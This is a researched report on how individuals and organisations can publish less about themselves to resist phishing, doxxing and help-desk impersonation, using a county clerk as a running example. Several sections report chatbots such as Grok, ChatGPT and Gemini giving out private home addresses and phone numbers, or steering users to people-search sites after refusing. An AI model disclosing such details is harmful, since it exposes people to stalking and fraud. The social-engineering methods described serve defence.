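
### Accounts and identities

Closing a social media account takes down its owner's posts, photographs and list of friends. Deleting only some posts may not be enough, since a phishing email may need only one or two true details. For people who keep their accounts, hiding the list of friends is a good first step, because people are much more likely to trust an email that seems to come from a friend. Their names may still appear on their friends' lists, though, and a stranger whose friend request they accept can see whatever their friends see.

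She can also keep her job, her family life and any anonymous accounts apart by using a different email address, phone number, username and photograph for each. An attacker who finds one identity then lacks a shared detail connecting it to the others. What she writes may still identify her, as Lermen and colleagues showed by matching anonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles. A chatbot can also make the connection for anyone who asks. Delimiter's *AI Chatbot Grok Doxxes Adult Performer Siri Dahl* relays a report that Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave users the legal name and birth date of a woman who works under a stage name.

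A second phone number is probably the most useful part of this separation. If the clerk gives shops and online forms a number she uses for nothing else, brokers collect that number instead of the one her family calls. A text from her "deputy" to the shopping number would also immediately look suspicious.

### An address that is not the home

A post office box keeps a person's home address off parcels, subscriptions and registration forms, so data brokers get fewer new copies of it. The address still appears on the deed to their house.

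Letters to public bodies are an easily overlooked source of personal details. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking several chatbots for his own details. ChatGPT gave a real phone number and home address, both a few years out of date, which seem to have come from a PDF of a records request he sent to the FTC in 2016.

Address-confidentiality programmes offer stronger protection to people in danger. Most US states run one. The state gives each participant a substitute address, forwards mail sent there, and generally requires public agencies to accept the substitute on their forms. New voter and driving-licence records then show the substitute. The programmes mainly serve survivors of domestic violence, stalking and sexual assault, but some states also admit public employees threatened because of their work.

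These programmes protect a new address much better than an old one. If the clerk enrols but stays in the house she bought years ago, the deed and every copy of it still show where she lives. Private companies often don't have to accept the substitute address, and any shop that has her real one can pass it to a broker.

### Recordings of voice and face

Software can imitate a voice from a short recording. Microsoft researchers described a system called VALL-E in 2023 that needed three seconds, and in 2024 OpenAI announced one that needed 15. Deleting most of her videos would therefore give a county clerk almost no protection against voice cloning. She would have to remove all of them, along with her voicemail greeting, and the county may well publish recordings of the meetings where she speaks. An attacker could also phone her and record the call.

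The people most at risk from someone's public recordings are those who trust that person's voice, such as a deputy or spouse. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. A police officer said he believed the criminals had downloaded videos of the colleagues beforehand. Calling a colleague back on a known number would defeat this trick, however many recordings are online.

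### Rewriting posts to hide the author

People who want to keep posting can rewrite their posts so that a model can't work out their age, location or job. Removing names is not enough, because models can infer these attributes from the remaining text.

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one model guesses the author's attributes from a text and explains which clues it used. Another model rewrites the text to blur those clues, and the two repeat the process on the new version. Across 13 models, this method hid more of the author's attributes than commercial anonymising tools did and kept the text more useful. In a separate study, 50 people preferred the versions rewritten by models.

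Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) went further in *IncogniText*, rewriting posts to suggest false values for the writer's private attributes. This cut the leakage of eight attributes by more than 90%. Both teams tested their methods against models that are now about two years old, so current models would probably recover more.

Even a good rewrite loses some detail or accuracy. Suppose the clerk complains on her anonymous forum that the deed-indexing screen freezes every Monday when the recording office opens. A safe version might say that some software at work is slow, which gives other users nothing they can act on. Adding a false clue would keep more detail but mislead readers about who is writing, which may be acceptable on an anonymous forum but would be a lie under her own name.

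### Closing the route to a page

If the clerk can't get a page taken down, she can try to have it removed from search results. Google's "Results about you" tool looks for results that show a person's phone number, home address or email address, and lets the person ask Google to remove them. Google generally keeps results from government sites, so the county's own pages would stay in search.

European law gives people a broader right to have search results about them removed. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine operator must, on request, stop showing results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The operator weighs the request against the public's interest, which counts for more if the person has a role in public life. The page stays online, and a search for other words can still find it. In 2019, the court ruled that EU law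 does not require operators to remove results worldwide.

A page can stay online after it disappears from search results, as happened with some shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharing a chat creates a snapshot at its own web address. Some of these snapshots appeared in Google's results in 2026. Many of the links still worked afterwards for anyone who had them, according to Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

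Delisting still helps against software agents that start from a search engine. Czybik and colleagues' models, for example, read only the first five results for each email address, so they would have missed a delisted page. Delisting does not help against an agent that goes straight to a list of people-search sites or uses a search engine that still lists the page.

Pushing a page down the search rankings is an even weaker defence. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* describes a researcher who gave Gemini, Google's chatbot, a colleague's name and got the colleague's private mobile number. The number came from a 2015 forum post that barely appeared in ordinary Google searches. The researcher, Meira Gilbert, is on a team studying how chatbots can find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots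 Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

### Chatbots that give out addresses

In December 2025, journalists at the technology site Futurism gave the free version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often with just the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok gave a correct, current home address for ten of them. It gave an outdated address for seven others, and four answers included an accurate work address. Grok flatly refused only once. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives.

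About a dozen answers concerned the wrong person, and these often listed people with similar names and their supposed addresses. A man with a grievance against the clerk could mistakenly go to the home of a stranger who shares her name.

Days earlier, Grok had also appeared to post a celebrity's exact home address on X, as Wilkins describes in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests from Futurism. xAI's terms of service forbid users from violating anyone's privacy, but the list of harmful requests in Grok's model card, the document that sets out how the model should behave, did not specifically mention stalking or requests for personal information.

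Chatbots can refuse to give out a home address but still help the user find one. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. When he asked where else he might look, Gemini named four people-search sites and suggested the county tax assessor's maps. ChatGPT listed only types of source, but named ten people-search companies when he asked for them. Sherman didn't name a target, so his questions test how chatbots handle general requests better than whether they would track down a particular person.

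The chatbots' behaviour also varies. In Novak's test in May 2026, ChatGPT gave out the old phone number, while Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok refused. Grok also recognised that he was asking about himself. One person's test doesn't show that xAI has fixed the problem, but the December results may no longer hold.

These refusals matter more for harassment than for fraud. A criminal with a system for researching thousands of people can run a model that never refuses. An angry resident who types the clerk's name into a chatbot may give up when it refuses, or may not know that people-search sites exist. Sherman notes that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker as the source of at least some of Grok's addresses, so the opt-outs in the previous section would also have removed some of what Grok found.

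#### Rules and removal forms

OpenAI's rules for its models distinguish a person's public role from their private life. In examples reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), the model should give a resident the phone number of the mayor's office but refuse to find the mayor's personal mobile number. Under that rule, a chatbot should give out a clerk's work email but not her home address.

The rule is looser when the user already has the data. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since revised, gives the example of a user who uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. In the example, the model should comply because reformatting adds little risk when the user can already read the file. That is sensible for a reunion organiser, but it would also let a criminal use the model to sort a copied staff list, as long as they didn't mention why.

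People can also ask OpenAI to keep their details out of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the request must include links to chats in which the details appear, reasons for removing them and proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID. People therefore have to question ChatGPT about themselves first. OpenAI decides case by case. A public role and an official source can count in favour of keeping the information, while sensitivity and a risk to someone's safety count against it, so the case for removing an address is stronger than the case for removing a job title. A successful request changes only ChatGPT's answers, not the original web page, search engines or other companies' chatbots.

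A different problem is that chatbots give some people's numbers to strangers who want to reach a business. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave out a private individual's number as the contact for a train company, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages or calls between August and October 2026 from people looking for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a clinic, among others. Most of those he could check had got his number from Gemini. It isn't clear whether the model had learned his number or made up one that happened to be his. If it made the number up, there is no page for him to delete. Gadget Review describes people in a similar position who were still getting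 calls months after they filed privacy requests with Google.

### What nobody can withdraw

In 2024, criminals circulated data stolen from National Public Data, a Florida company that sold background checks. The files held about 2.9 billion rows of names, addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers, but covered far fewer people, because someone who had moved several times had several rows. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked, counted 134 million different email addresses. Most of the people listed had never dealt with the company, which has since gone bankrupt, leaving no one to ask for deletion.

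The malware researchers at vx-underground looked up a number of people in the stolen files and reported that those who had used data opt-out services were missing. The check was informal, but it suggests that opting out can protect people's data from later thefts.

After a theft, the only remedy is to make the stolen facts out of date. The clerk can change her mobile number in an afternoon, but she would have to move house to change her address.

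Relatives and friends also publish information about her, which she can't control. Her spouse may post a photograph of their anniversary dinner, and a cousin may wish her a happy birthday by name. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how well the writing of Twitter users could be predicted. About 95% of the achievable accuracy was available from their contacts' posts alone, and posts from eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy available from the user's own. The study measured how predictable users' words were, so it is better evidence that contacts reveal someone's interests and habits than that they reveal an address or phone number.

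If the clerk deletes a personal website, the Internet Archive may still have copies from years ago, which anyone with the old address can open. She can ask the archive to exclude them, but she has no way to find copies that people saved privately.

### What it costs to be hard to find

Closing an account may be less unpleasant than people expect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Compared with users who kept their accounts, those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and reported slightly better wellbeing, on an index that included anxiety, but knew less about the news. The typical user still wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for the four weeks, so most people evidently feel they are losing something.

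Pruning an account's post history takes longer than closing the account. The Reddit users that Du and colleagues profiled had an average of 857 posts and comments. At half a minute each, reading them all would take about seven hours. If 3% were revealing, as in the histories that Khan and colleagues studied, the user would have about 26 to rewrite or delete, and a tool that found them would save most of the work. The user would have to repeat the check after posting more.

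People who can't be found online can also miss out on work. In a 2018 survey for CareerBuilder, 47% of employers said they were less likely to interview a candidate they couldn't find online. CareerBuilder makes its money from online recruitment, and employers may not do what they say in surveys. But estate agents, freelancers and journalists need strangers to be able to reach them.

They can publish one way to reach them and keep the rest private. Novak gives out one phone number freely as a line for spam. When he asked Gemini for his phone number, it refused and pointed to the email addresses he had published. An official contact gives honest searchers, and the chatbots that answer them, an alternative to a private one. The clerk already has such a contact in her office email.

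### The clerk's own copies

Of the seven facts, she can best protect her mobile number, by changing it and giving the new one only to people she trusts. Her home address is much harder to protect, unless she moves and buys the next house without putting her name on the deed. Hiding her friends list and deleting family posts removes her spouse's name from her own accounts, but it still appears on the deed and in her spouse's posts.

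She may also be publishing facts about the county. If her LinkedIn profile lists experience with the records system, it reveals the supplier, and a photograph of the office party may identify her deputy. She can delete both in a few minutes, but the county's own pages still give the same two facts, along with her name, job title and office email, and only the county can decide whether to change those pages.

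## Publishing less about an organisation's staff and structure

An organisation such as the county controls its own website, job adverts and press releases, so it can change them without help from brokers, relatives or search engines. It first needs to know what an attacker gains from each item.

### What each disclosure adds to a pretext

For *Panning for Gold* (2017), Edwards, Larson and colleagues interviewed six penetration testers, people whom companies pay to attack them and report the weaknesses. For deception by email, by phone and in person, the testers separated the facts an attack can't start without from those that only make it more convincing.

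| What the organisation discloses | What it adds to a pretext | Testers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory with job titles | Someone to deceive, and a colleague to impersonate | Essential for all three |
| Organisation chart | A manager whose requests the target would expect | Essential for all three |
| Predictable email format | The addresses of people the website doesn't list | Essential for email |
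| Supplier announcement | An outside company to impersonate | Helpful by email and phone, essential in person |
| Automatic out-of-office reply | Dates when nobody can check with the absent person, and often a stand-in's name | Essential for one kind of attack |
| Staff profiles on networking sites | Projects, interests and contacts | Helpful |
| Job advert that names software | A product for a fake IT notice to mention | Not rated |

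A directory also supplies the coworker's name, the kind of detail with the best evidence of making a message more convincing.

In one example from Edwards and colleagues, an attacker finds one personnel officer's name on a company's website and another's on LinkedIn, and works out their email addresses from the format of other addresses on the company's site. He then sends both a harmless question. Their replies confirm the addresses and include their email signatures. He then sends one of them an infected spreadsheet that appears to come from the other, with the other's real signature.

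Taking both officers off the website would not have prevented this if their replies still included full signatures. Automatic replies cause the same problem, because they go to anyone who writes. Many email systems can send outsiders a shorter version that gives only a general office address, while colleagues see the dates and the stand-in's name.

### Measuring the exposure automatically

Edwards and colleagues also wrote a program that does this research. Starting from a company's web address, it collects contact details and documents from the site, then looks for employees among the social media accounts connected to the company. They ran it on 13 water, gas and electricity companies and found enough material for targeted email and phone attacks on 12 of them.

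The companies' own websites supplied more than five times as many essential facts as employees' profiles did, including every phone number and email address. A company can remove information from its own website, but customers need many of those contact details. The program was unreliable at recognising employees. In a test on law firms, only 58% of the people it picked out were on the firms' staff lists. At that rate, about 50 of the 128 "employees" it found at the utilities worked elsewhere, although some may have been new staff missing from a list.

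Five other organisations tried the program. The results did not shock any of them into stricter security, but most wanted to repeat the scan regularly to see whether their defences were improving. One asked for examples that named people. The researchers had reported only totals, because naming employees could distress them or lead to disciplinary action.

Documents on an organisation's website can contain metadata, which is information that readers don't normally see, such as the author's name and the software used. *Plenty of Phish in the Sea* (Urban, Große-Kampmann and colleagues, 2020) examined the metadata in documents from 30 organisations, mostly large companies. It exposed employees' names at 90% of the organisations and outside partners at 81%. Of the 22,361 email addresses the researchers found, 6,335 appeared only in metadata. Deleting metadata before uploading a document takes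 almost no effort and doesn't affect readers, so it is probably the best place for an organisation to start.

Organisations can run similar checks with free tools. *Analyzing social engineering automation*, in ERCIM News, describes a study that found these tools mainly automate searching and none handled a whole attack. A person still had to judge which results mattered, a job that language models can now do.

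Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita (2026), in *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures*, have language models profile an institution's own staff in order to protect them. Whaling is spear phishing aimed at senior people. Japanese universities publish their professors' grants, projects and collaborators for the sake of transparency, so the researchers assume that attackers will find this information. Their system works in four steps:

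1. A model builds a profile of the professor from public sources, as an attacker would.
2. A model lists the situations an attacker could exploit, such as a grant report that is due soon.
3. A model combines these with internal information, such as who approves spending, into a defence profile.
4. When an email arrives, a model compares it with the defence profile, rates the risk and explains its reasoning. The professor decides what to do.

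In a trial with two professors, the system flagged fake messages about research funding and advised the recipient to confirm them through another channel. It rated a harmless newspaper article as low to moderate risk. The trial used only a few sample emails and did not compare the system with an ordinary filter, so it shows that the steps work together but not that they prevent attacks. The defence profile would also be valuable to steal, because it combines public facts with approval chains that outsiders can't see.

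### Staff who are still listed elsewhere

An organisation's employees will still appear on LinkedIn, in conference programmes and in business-information services after it deletes its staff page. Scattered Spider got employees' names from earlier data breaches, which no organisation can undo. Urban and colleagues found that 8,994 of the 18,873 employees they identified, or 48%, appeared in data leaks or had revealing public profiles. The leaks came from other services where people had registered with a work email address, so the researchers suggest that staff use that address only when necessary.

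Hiding email addresses has limited value too. According to MITRE ATT&CK, attackers can sometimes query an organisation's login service and learn from its responses which addresses exist. Urban and colleagues calculated that guessing addresses from the usual format would have given them 52% more per company on average.

Suppose the county deletes its staff page and asks its 50 employees not to name it on their own profiles. If each has a 90% chance of complying, about five will still be visible, and the chance that nobody is visible is 0.5%. If the county focuses on the three people who can approve payments, the chance that none of them is visible is 73%, assuming nobody else names them. Such a policy is therefore more likely to hide a few people with valuable access than a whole workforce. CPNI's *My Digital Footprint*, a British security campaign, is meant for employees with this kind of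 access.

### What the official advice expects

In the United States, MITRE ATT&CK's *Pre-compromise* (2020) and CISA's guidance on social engineering give advice on this subject. British advice comes from the NCSC, the Home Office's *Controlling Your Exposure* (2019) for government departments, and *Secure Online Presence* by CPNI, the agency that advised on physical and personnel security.

| Source | What organisations should do | Expected effect or limit |
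|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Regularly check and clean up job adverts, websites and social media | Preventive controls can't easily stop reconnaissance |
| CISA | Give out nothing about structure or networks unless certain the person is entitled to it | Callers can't piece the organisation together by phone |
| NCSC | Remove what visitors don't need, especially about senior staff, and write a digital-footprint policy | Messages become less convincing, but some phishing always gets through |
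| Home Office | Monitor what is public about the department and fix what is dangerous | Attacks become harder to plan, less likely and less damaging |
| CPNI | Ask whether the site's main users really need each item | Hostile researchers lose confidence |

MITRE ATT&CK, the most cautious of these sources, suggests watching for later stages of an attack, because an attacker reading a staff page looks like any other visitor.

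CPNI is more optimistic. In research it commissioned, people planning an attack were discouraged when they couldn't confirm their assumptions or learn about an organisation's structure and personalities. They thought the hardest targets were organisations that showed they had security measures but gave few details. CPNI's page does not give the number of participants or the test method. The findings are also about people planning to enter a building, who risk being caught there. A criminal who sends emails from another country risks much less and has less reason to be put off by missing information.

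### How criminals got past Co-op's security questions

In April 2025, criminals attacked several British retailers, including Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, explained to MPs how the criminals got in, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025):

1. Someone impersonated a Co-op employee and asked for the employee's account to be reset.
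2. The impostor answered several security questions correctly.
3. Co-op reset the account.
4. About an hour later, the criminals began to misuse it. Co-op's systems noticed within minutes, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts.
5. The criminals still managed to copy members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth.

The following week, software inside Co-op's network tried to contact a website controlled by the criminals. Co-op blocked it before any ransomware could run, but had to rebuild about 40 important systems and took around two weeks to restore service. Its leaders had rehearsed this scenario, which helped them respond but did not stop the reset.

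Elsey did not say what the security questions were, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers came from a public page, a data broker or an earlier theft. Wells Fargo's *Scattered Spider a global menace* gives more detail about a previous attack on a casino by Scattered Spider. The group researched an employee whose job details were on social media, then persuaded the help desk in ten minutes to reset that person's password.

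In these attacks, security training for the impersonated employee would not have helped, because the criminals deceive the help desk and may never contact that employee. The testers whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed avoided sending deceptive emails to IT staff, who are harder to fool. But a criminal who calls a help desk has good reason to impersonate IT staff, because their accounts have more privileges.

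*The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* (Cardiet, 2026) summarises a US criminal complaint that describes such a case. In May 2025, callers allegedly posed as employees of a luxury retailer and asked its help desk to reset the employees' passwords and the phones used to approve their logins. Within two to three hours, the callers controlled three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators. Cardiet, who works for a security company, points out that this kind of reset defeats even phishing-resistant login, because the help desk registers the criminal's device as the employee's.

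In both cases, the help desk could have stopped the attack by hanging up and calling the employee on the number in the staff records, because the real employee would have said they had not asked for a reset. But Axios' *How Scattered Spider hackers are wreaking havoc on corporate America* (2025) reports that the group also takes over people's mobile numbers, known as SIM swapping, so a call to a mobile can reach the criminal. A caller may also claim to have lost the phone, a common reason for a genuine reset. For such callers, and for anyone with an administrator's account, the help desk could ask the employee's manager to confirm the request after speaking to the employee in person.

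After the attacks on retailers, the NCSC's *Incidents impacting retailers* told organisations to review how their help desks check a staff member's identity before resetting a password, particularly for accounts with special privileges.

### Why a public fact can't prove who someone is

A security question is useful only if the real employee is more likely than an impostor to answer it correctly. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for a reset is an impostor, and real employees answer correctly 95% of the time.

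| How often an impostor answers correctly | Chance that a caller who answers correctly is an impostor |
|---|---|
| 5% (has to guess) | About 1 in 19,000 |
| 95% (has researched the employee) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% (is reading from a stolen file) | About 1 in 950 |

Once impostors can look up the answer to a security question, the help desk learns nothing by asking it. If impostors never get the answer wrong, a correct answer is even a slight reason for suspicion, because real employees sometimes forget.

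Asking more questions helps only if an impostor has to find each answer separately. An impostor with a 5% chance of answering each of three unrelated questions correctly would pass all three once in 8,000 attempts on average. But if an employee's date of birth, address and start date are in the same stolen file, three questions are no harder than one. The data that criminals copied from Co-op contains the kind of facts that many organisations ask customers to confirm.

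A fact that anyone can find must therefore never serve as proof of identity. The same applies to facts that someone could buy or steal, because an organisation rarely knows which of its employees' details have leaked. Better proof comes from something only the employee controls, such as a security key, or from a colleague who recognises them.

Under this rule, an attacker who learns an employee's date of birth can still use it in a story, but not to open an account. Hiding information about an organisation can make the rule harder to follow. If a county hides its staff list, employees may start to think that anyone who knows the deputy's name must be an insider, which they have less reason to think when the list is public. No study appears to have tested whether hiding information makes staff more trusting, but an organisation that hides facts should tell its staff to behave as though outsiders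 know them.

### Checks that don't depend on secrecy

An organisation can also publish a role mailbox, an address for an office instead of a person, and add checks that work no matter how much the attacker knows. The table assumes that staff follow the rules.

| Deception | Publishing less | Role mailbox | Call to a known number | Second approver | Security key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with new bank details | Makes the story vaguer | Hides who handles invoices | Stops it | Stops it unless both people believe the story | No effect |
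| Fake login page | Makes the story vaguer | Keeps the message from reaching one person directly | Stops it if the employee calls first | No effect | Stops it |
| Help-desk reset | Leaves fewer employees to imitate | No effect | Stops it unless the criminal controls the number | Stops it unless the approver is fooled too | No effect, since the reset replaces the key |
| Request for residents' records | Makes the story vaguer | Hides who holds the records | Stops it | Stops it if the rule covers records | No effect |

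Publishing less makes each of these deceptions a little harder but stops none of them, whereas each check stops at least one outright. Czybik and colleagues, who compared personalised and generic phishing emails, recommend both approaches. According to BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, they advise making personal information harder to link together and planning on the assumption that some accounts will still be compromised.

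Several people usually read a role mailbox, so a deceptive message has several chances to reach someone careless, although a colleague may also notice that something is wrong. Staff also need to sign replies with the office's name. Otherwise, an attacker who asks a harmless question will get a staff member's name and signature, as in the example from Edwards and colleagues.

The number for a call-back has to come from the organisation's own records. *Protect your business online*, official advice for firms in Northern Ireland, warns staff not to use the contact details in the message or "reply all", since a criminal may control the other addresses. Employees should also check calls that appear to come from the IT help desk, because criminals pose as help desk staff, according to the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*. An employee who gets such a call can hang up and ring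 the help desk.

A second approver adds little if they rely on the first approver's word that everything is in order, so each needs to check the request separately. A criminal can use out-of-office replies to send an invoice on a day when one approver is away and the other is under pressure to act alone.

These checks cost little compared with the losses from an attack. A help desk that handled 1,000 resets a month and spent three minutes on each call-back would spend 600 hours a year on them, or $24,000 at $40 an hour. The luxury retailer in the US complaint reportedly lost about $2 million, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 80 years.

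### Who pays for organisational opacity

The penetration testers told Edwards and colleagues that organisations have to disclose much of the useful information in order to do business. Hiding it therefore inconveniences honest people as well:

- **Customers and suppliers** can't reach the person who knows about their case. They also find it harder to spot impostors. If a county publishes no names, a supplier has no way to look up whether "Daniel from accounts" works there.
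- **Job applicants** have the same difficulty with recruiters, whom criminals sometimes impersonate. An advert that mentions only "records software" also gives applicants less idea of whether they are qualified.
- **Journalists** have to go through a press office, which may be slower and less willing to help than the person who did the work.
- **Security researchers** who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. An organisation can fix this cheaply by publishing a security.txt file, a standard text file on its website that gives a contact for such reports.
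- **Colleagues** can't verify each other if the organisation hides its directory from them too.

The most dangerous drawback of publishing less is that colleagues may struggle to find contact details, because they need the right number to verify a caller by calling back. Scattered Spider targets large companies and the outside firms that run their help desks, according to a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). Workers at an outside firm may never have met the employees they help and can't recognise their voices, so they have the greatest need for an accurate internal directory that includes the name of each employee's manager.

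An organisation can avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing general contact details instead of the names of individual staff. For example, a county could list a phone number that anyone can call to check whether an employee or a request is genuine. The person who answers should confirm only details the caller already has, or the line will become another source of names.

### Which of the clerk's facts go

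The county itself publishes four of the seven facts about the clerk.

The name and post of the government employee who keeps residents' records stay public, because residents need to know who she is. Hiding the rest of a government's staff list raises legal questions that a private company doesn't face.

The county can replace her email address with one for the recording office. This makes it a little harder to write to her directly, but anyone who knows the county's usual email format can still work out hers.

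The deputy's name is the most useful one to remove, because it gives an attacker a colleague to impersonate. Removing it causes residents little inconvenience, provided that someone still answers enquiries when the clerk is away. The name may still appear in old newsletters or on the deputy's own LinkedIn profile.

The supplier's name will probably remain in the contract notice. The county can leave it out of job adverts, remove it from document metadata and ask the supplier not to name the county as a customer, but an agent that searches contract notices would still find it.

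The county's help desk should also stop accepting the clerk's mobile number, home address or spouse's name as proof of identity when a caller asks for a new password, because a stranger can buy all three from a people-search site.

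## Whether people with less information online are attacked less

Deleting records helps against fraud and harassment only if attacks then fall. The clerk could have most of her listings removed and still receive as many deceptive messages as before. Researchers have studied this question by comparing people whom criminals targeted with people they left alone, and by running experiments that put contact details online and then hid them.

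### Who receives phishing and malware

*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that Gmail detected between April and August 2020. An average of 17 million users received at least one each week. The researchers compared these users with a random sample of users who received none, and estimated how the odds of being targeted varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant.

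| Characteristic | Compared with | Average weekly odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Email address in a known data breach | Not in one | 5.20 |
| Very active on Gmail | Inactive | 5.18 |
| Has set up a way to recover the account | Has not | 2.34 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | Aged 18 to 24 | 1.64 |
| Uses two-factor login | Password only | 1.34 |
| Uses only a mobile device | Uses several kinds of device | 0.80 |

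The first row is the best evidence that exposure matters. Simoiu and colleagues think that criminals collect email addresses, and perhaps details such as age and country, from stolen databases. But people who sign up for more online services are more likely both to appear in a breach and to be on marketing lists that criminals can obtain. The researchers adjusted for age, country, devices and Gmail activity, but not for how widely people had given out their address. The ratio also varied widely across the weeks, with a standard deviation of 4.43.

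The row on two-factor login shows how such comparisons can mislead. Two-factor login protects people and does not attract criminals, but it is associated with higher risk, probably because people who expect attacks are more likely to turn it on.

Even if breaches cause attacks, the clerk can't delete herself from a stolen database. Gmail's data also leaves out many of the attacks that personal details would help, because the researchers counted an email as phishing only if it contained a link that Google had identified as dangerous. A message from a fake deputy that asks for a spreadsheet, with no link, would not count.

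### Attackers who choose their victims

In *Are You at Risk?*, Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues studied attackers who research their targets and send them emails carrying malware. The security company Symantec had blocked these emails in 2013 and 2014. At 82 organisations, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for 4,150 employees who had been sent such an email and 12,031 colleagues who had not. Each odds ratio below compares one group with everyone else in the sample.

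| LinkedIn connections | Odds ratio | Job level | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Support staff | 3.46 |
| 1 to 250 | 8.73 | Managers | 2.63 |
| 251 to 500 | 1.40 | Directors | 1.79 |
| More than 500 | 0.62 | Executives | 1.45 |
| | | Interns | 0.16 |

The odds ratio for being attacked peaks among people with a few connections and falls below 1 for people with the most. If a larger public profile attracted attackers, it should rise steadily with the number of connections. The very low figure for people with no connections could mean that attackers overlook bare profiles. But the researchers calculated each ratio separately, so it could also reflect these people's jobs, since an intern, for example, has few connections and little access to anything worth stealing.

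The researchers may also have matched some employees to the profiles of other people with the same name, because they searched LinkedIn for the name in each work email address. Random mistakes would pull the ratios towards 1 and could not produce a figure as low as 0.05, but mistakes more common in one group could. Thonnard and colleagues warn that their results for individuals depend strongly on which profiles this method found.

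Support staff, including personal assistants, were more likely to be targeted than the executives they work for, perhaps because they handle executives' email and open attachments from strangers.

People's field of work seems to matter even more. Lee (2012) compared academics who had received targeted malware with academics who had not. The odds of being targeted were about 12 times higher in social studies than in other subjects (95% interval 5 to 27), and about 85% lower in medicine and dentistry. The attackers presumably wanted what these social scientists knew, and removing all their personal details from the web would not have changed that.

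A job can make someone both visible and worth attacking, which is the main problem with using studies like those by Lee and by Thonnard and colleagues to judge whether removing information reduces attacks. A clerk in a public post, for example, is easy to find, and her access to records and payments makes her an attractive target. A fairer comparison would be with people who hold the same post but have less information online, and neither study had such a group.

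### Posting an address and taking it down

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what is public. In 2002, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, created more than 250 email addresses, used each in only one place, and counted the spam that arrived over six months. According to its report, *Why Am I Getting All This Spam?* (2003), 97% of the 8,842 spam emails went to addresses on public web pages. Only six addresses were on such pages, two on each of three websites, according to IT World Canada's *Study answers*. The researchers left one address on each site for the whole period and removed the other after two weeks.

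| Website | Spam to the address left up | Spam to the address taken down | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GetNetWise, a popular site on online safety | 6,035 | 894 | 85% |
| The group's own site | 1,176 | 260 | 78% |
| Consumer Privacy Guide, a newer site | 200 | 44 | 78% |

The addresses that were taken down still received a few emails on some days, even months later, while those that stayed up could receive 30 or more a day. Spammers had evidently copied the addresses within two weeks but soon stopped using most of the copies. The percentages are rough because each condition had only one address per site, but the reduction was similar on all three sites.

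Addresses written in a disguised form, such as "name at example dot com", received no spam. The disguise defeated the simple address-collecting programs of 2002, but a language model can read such an address as easily as a person can. Hiding addresses also did not stop spammers from guessing them. One spammer tried every combination of letters at the group's domain and sent 8,506 emails before the staff blocked them.

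Filters can work as well as removal against spam. In a separate test, the FTC posted email addresses on 50 websites and counted the spam they received over five weeks. Addresses at a provider with no filter received 8,885 spam emails, while those at a provider with one received 1,208, or 86% fewer. Filters are much weaker against tailored messages, as the TU Braunschweig test showed.

### Hiding the owners of domain names

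WHOIS, the public directory of internet domain registrations, is a closer parallel to a data broker's listing. For many years, anyone could look up a domain and see its owner's name, postal address, phone number and email address. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, collect these details under rules set by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

Piscitello (2007), in *Is the WHOIS Service a Source for email Addresses for Spammers?*, describes an experiment by ICANN's security committee. The committee registered 40 domains with four levels of protection, published the contact addresses nowhere else, and counted spam for 90 days.

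| Protection (ten domains each) | Spam to the address in the directory | Spam to other addresses at the same domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83,016 | 195,354 |
| Limits on automated lookups | 1,404 | 1,475 |
| Registrar's contact details shown instead of the owner's | 118 | 166 |
| Both | 19 | 22 |

Hiding an address may prevent less spam than the reduction of more than 99% in the first column suggests, because spam to addresses that nobody had published (second column) fell just as steeply. One possible explanation is that the services that replaced the owner's details usually filtered spam too. Another is that spammers found the domains in the directory and then guessed other addresses at those domains. The domains with limits on lookups also had different endings (.org and .de) from those with no protection (.com and .info), and spammers may prefer some endings to others.

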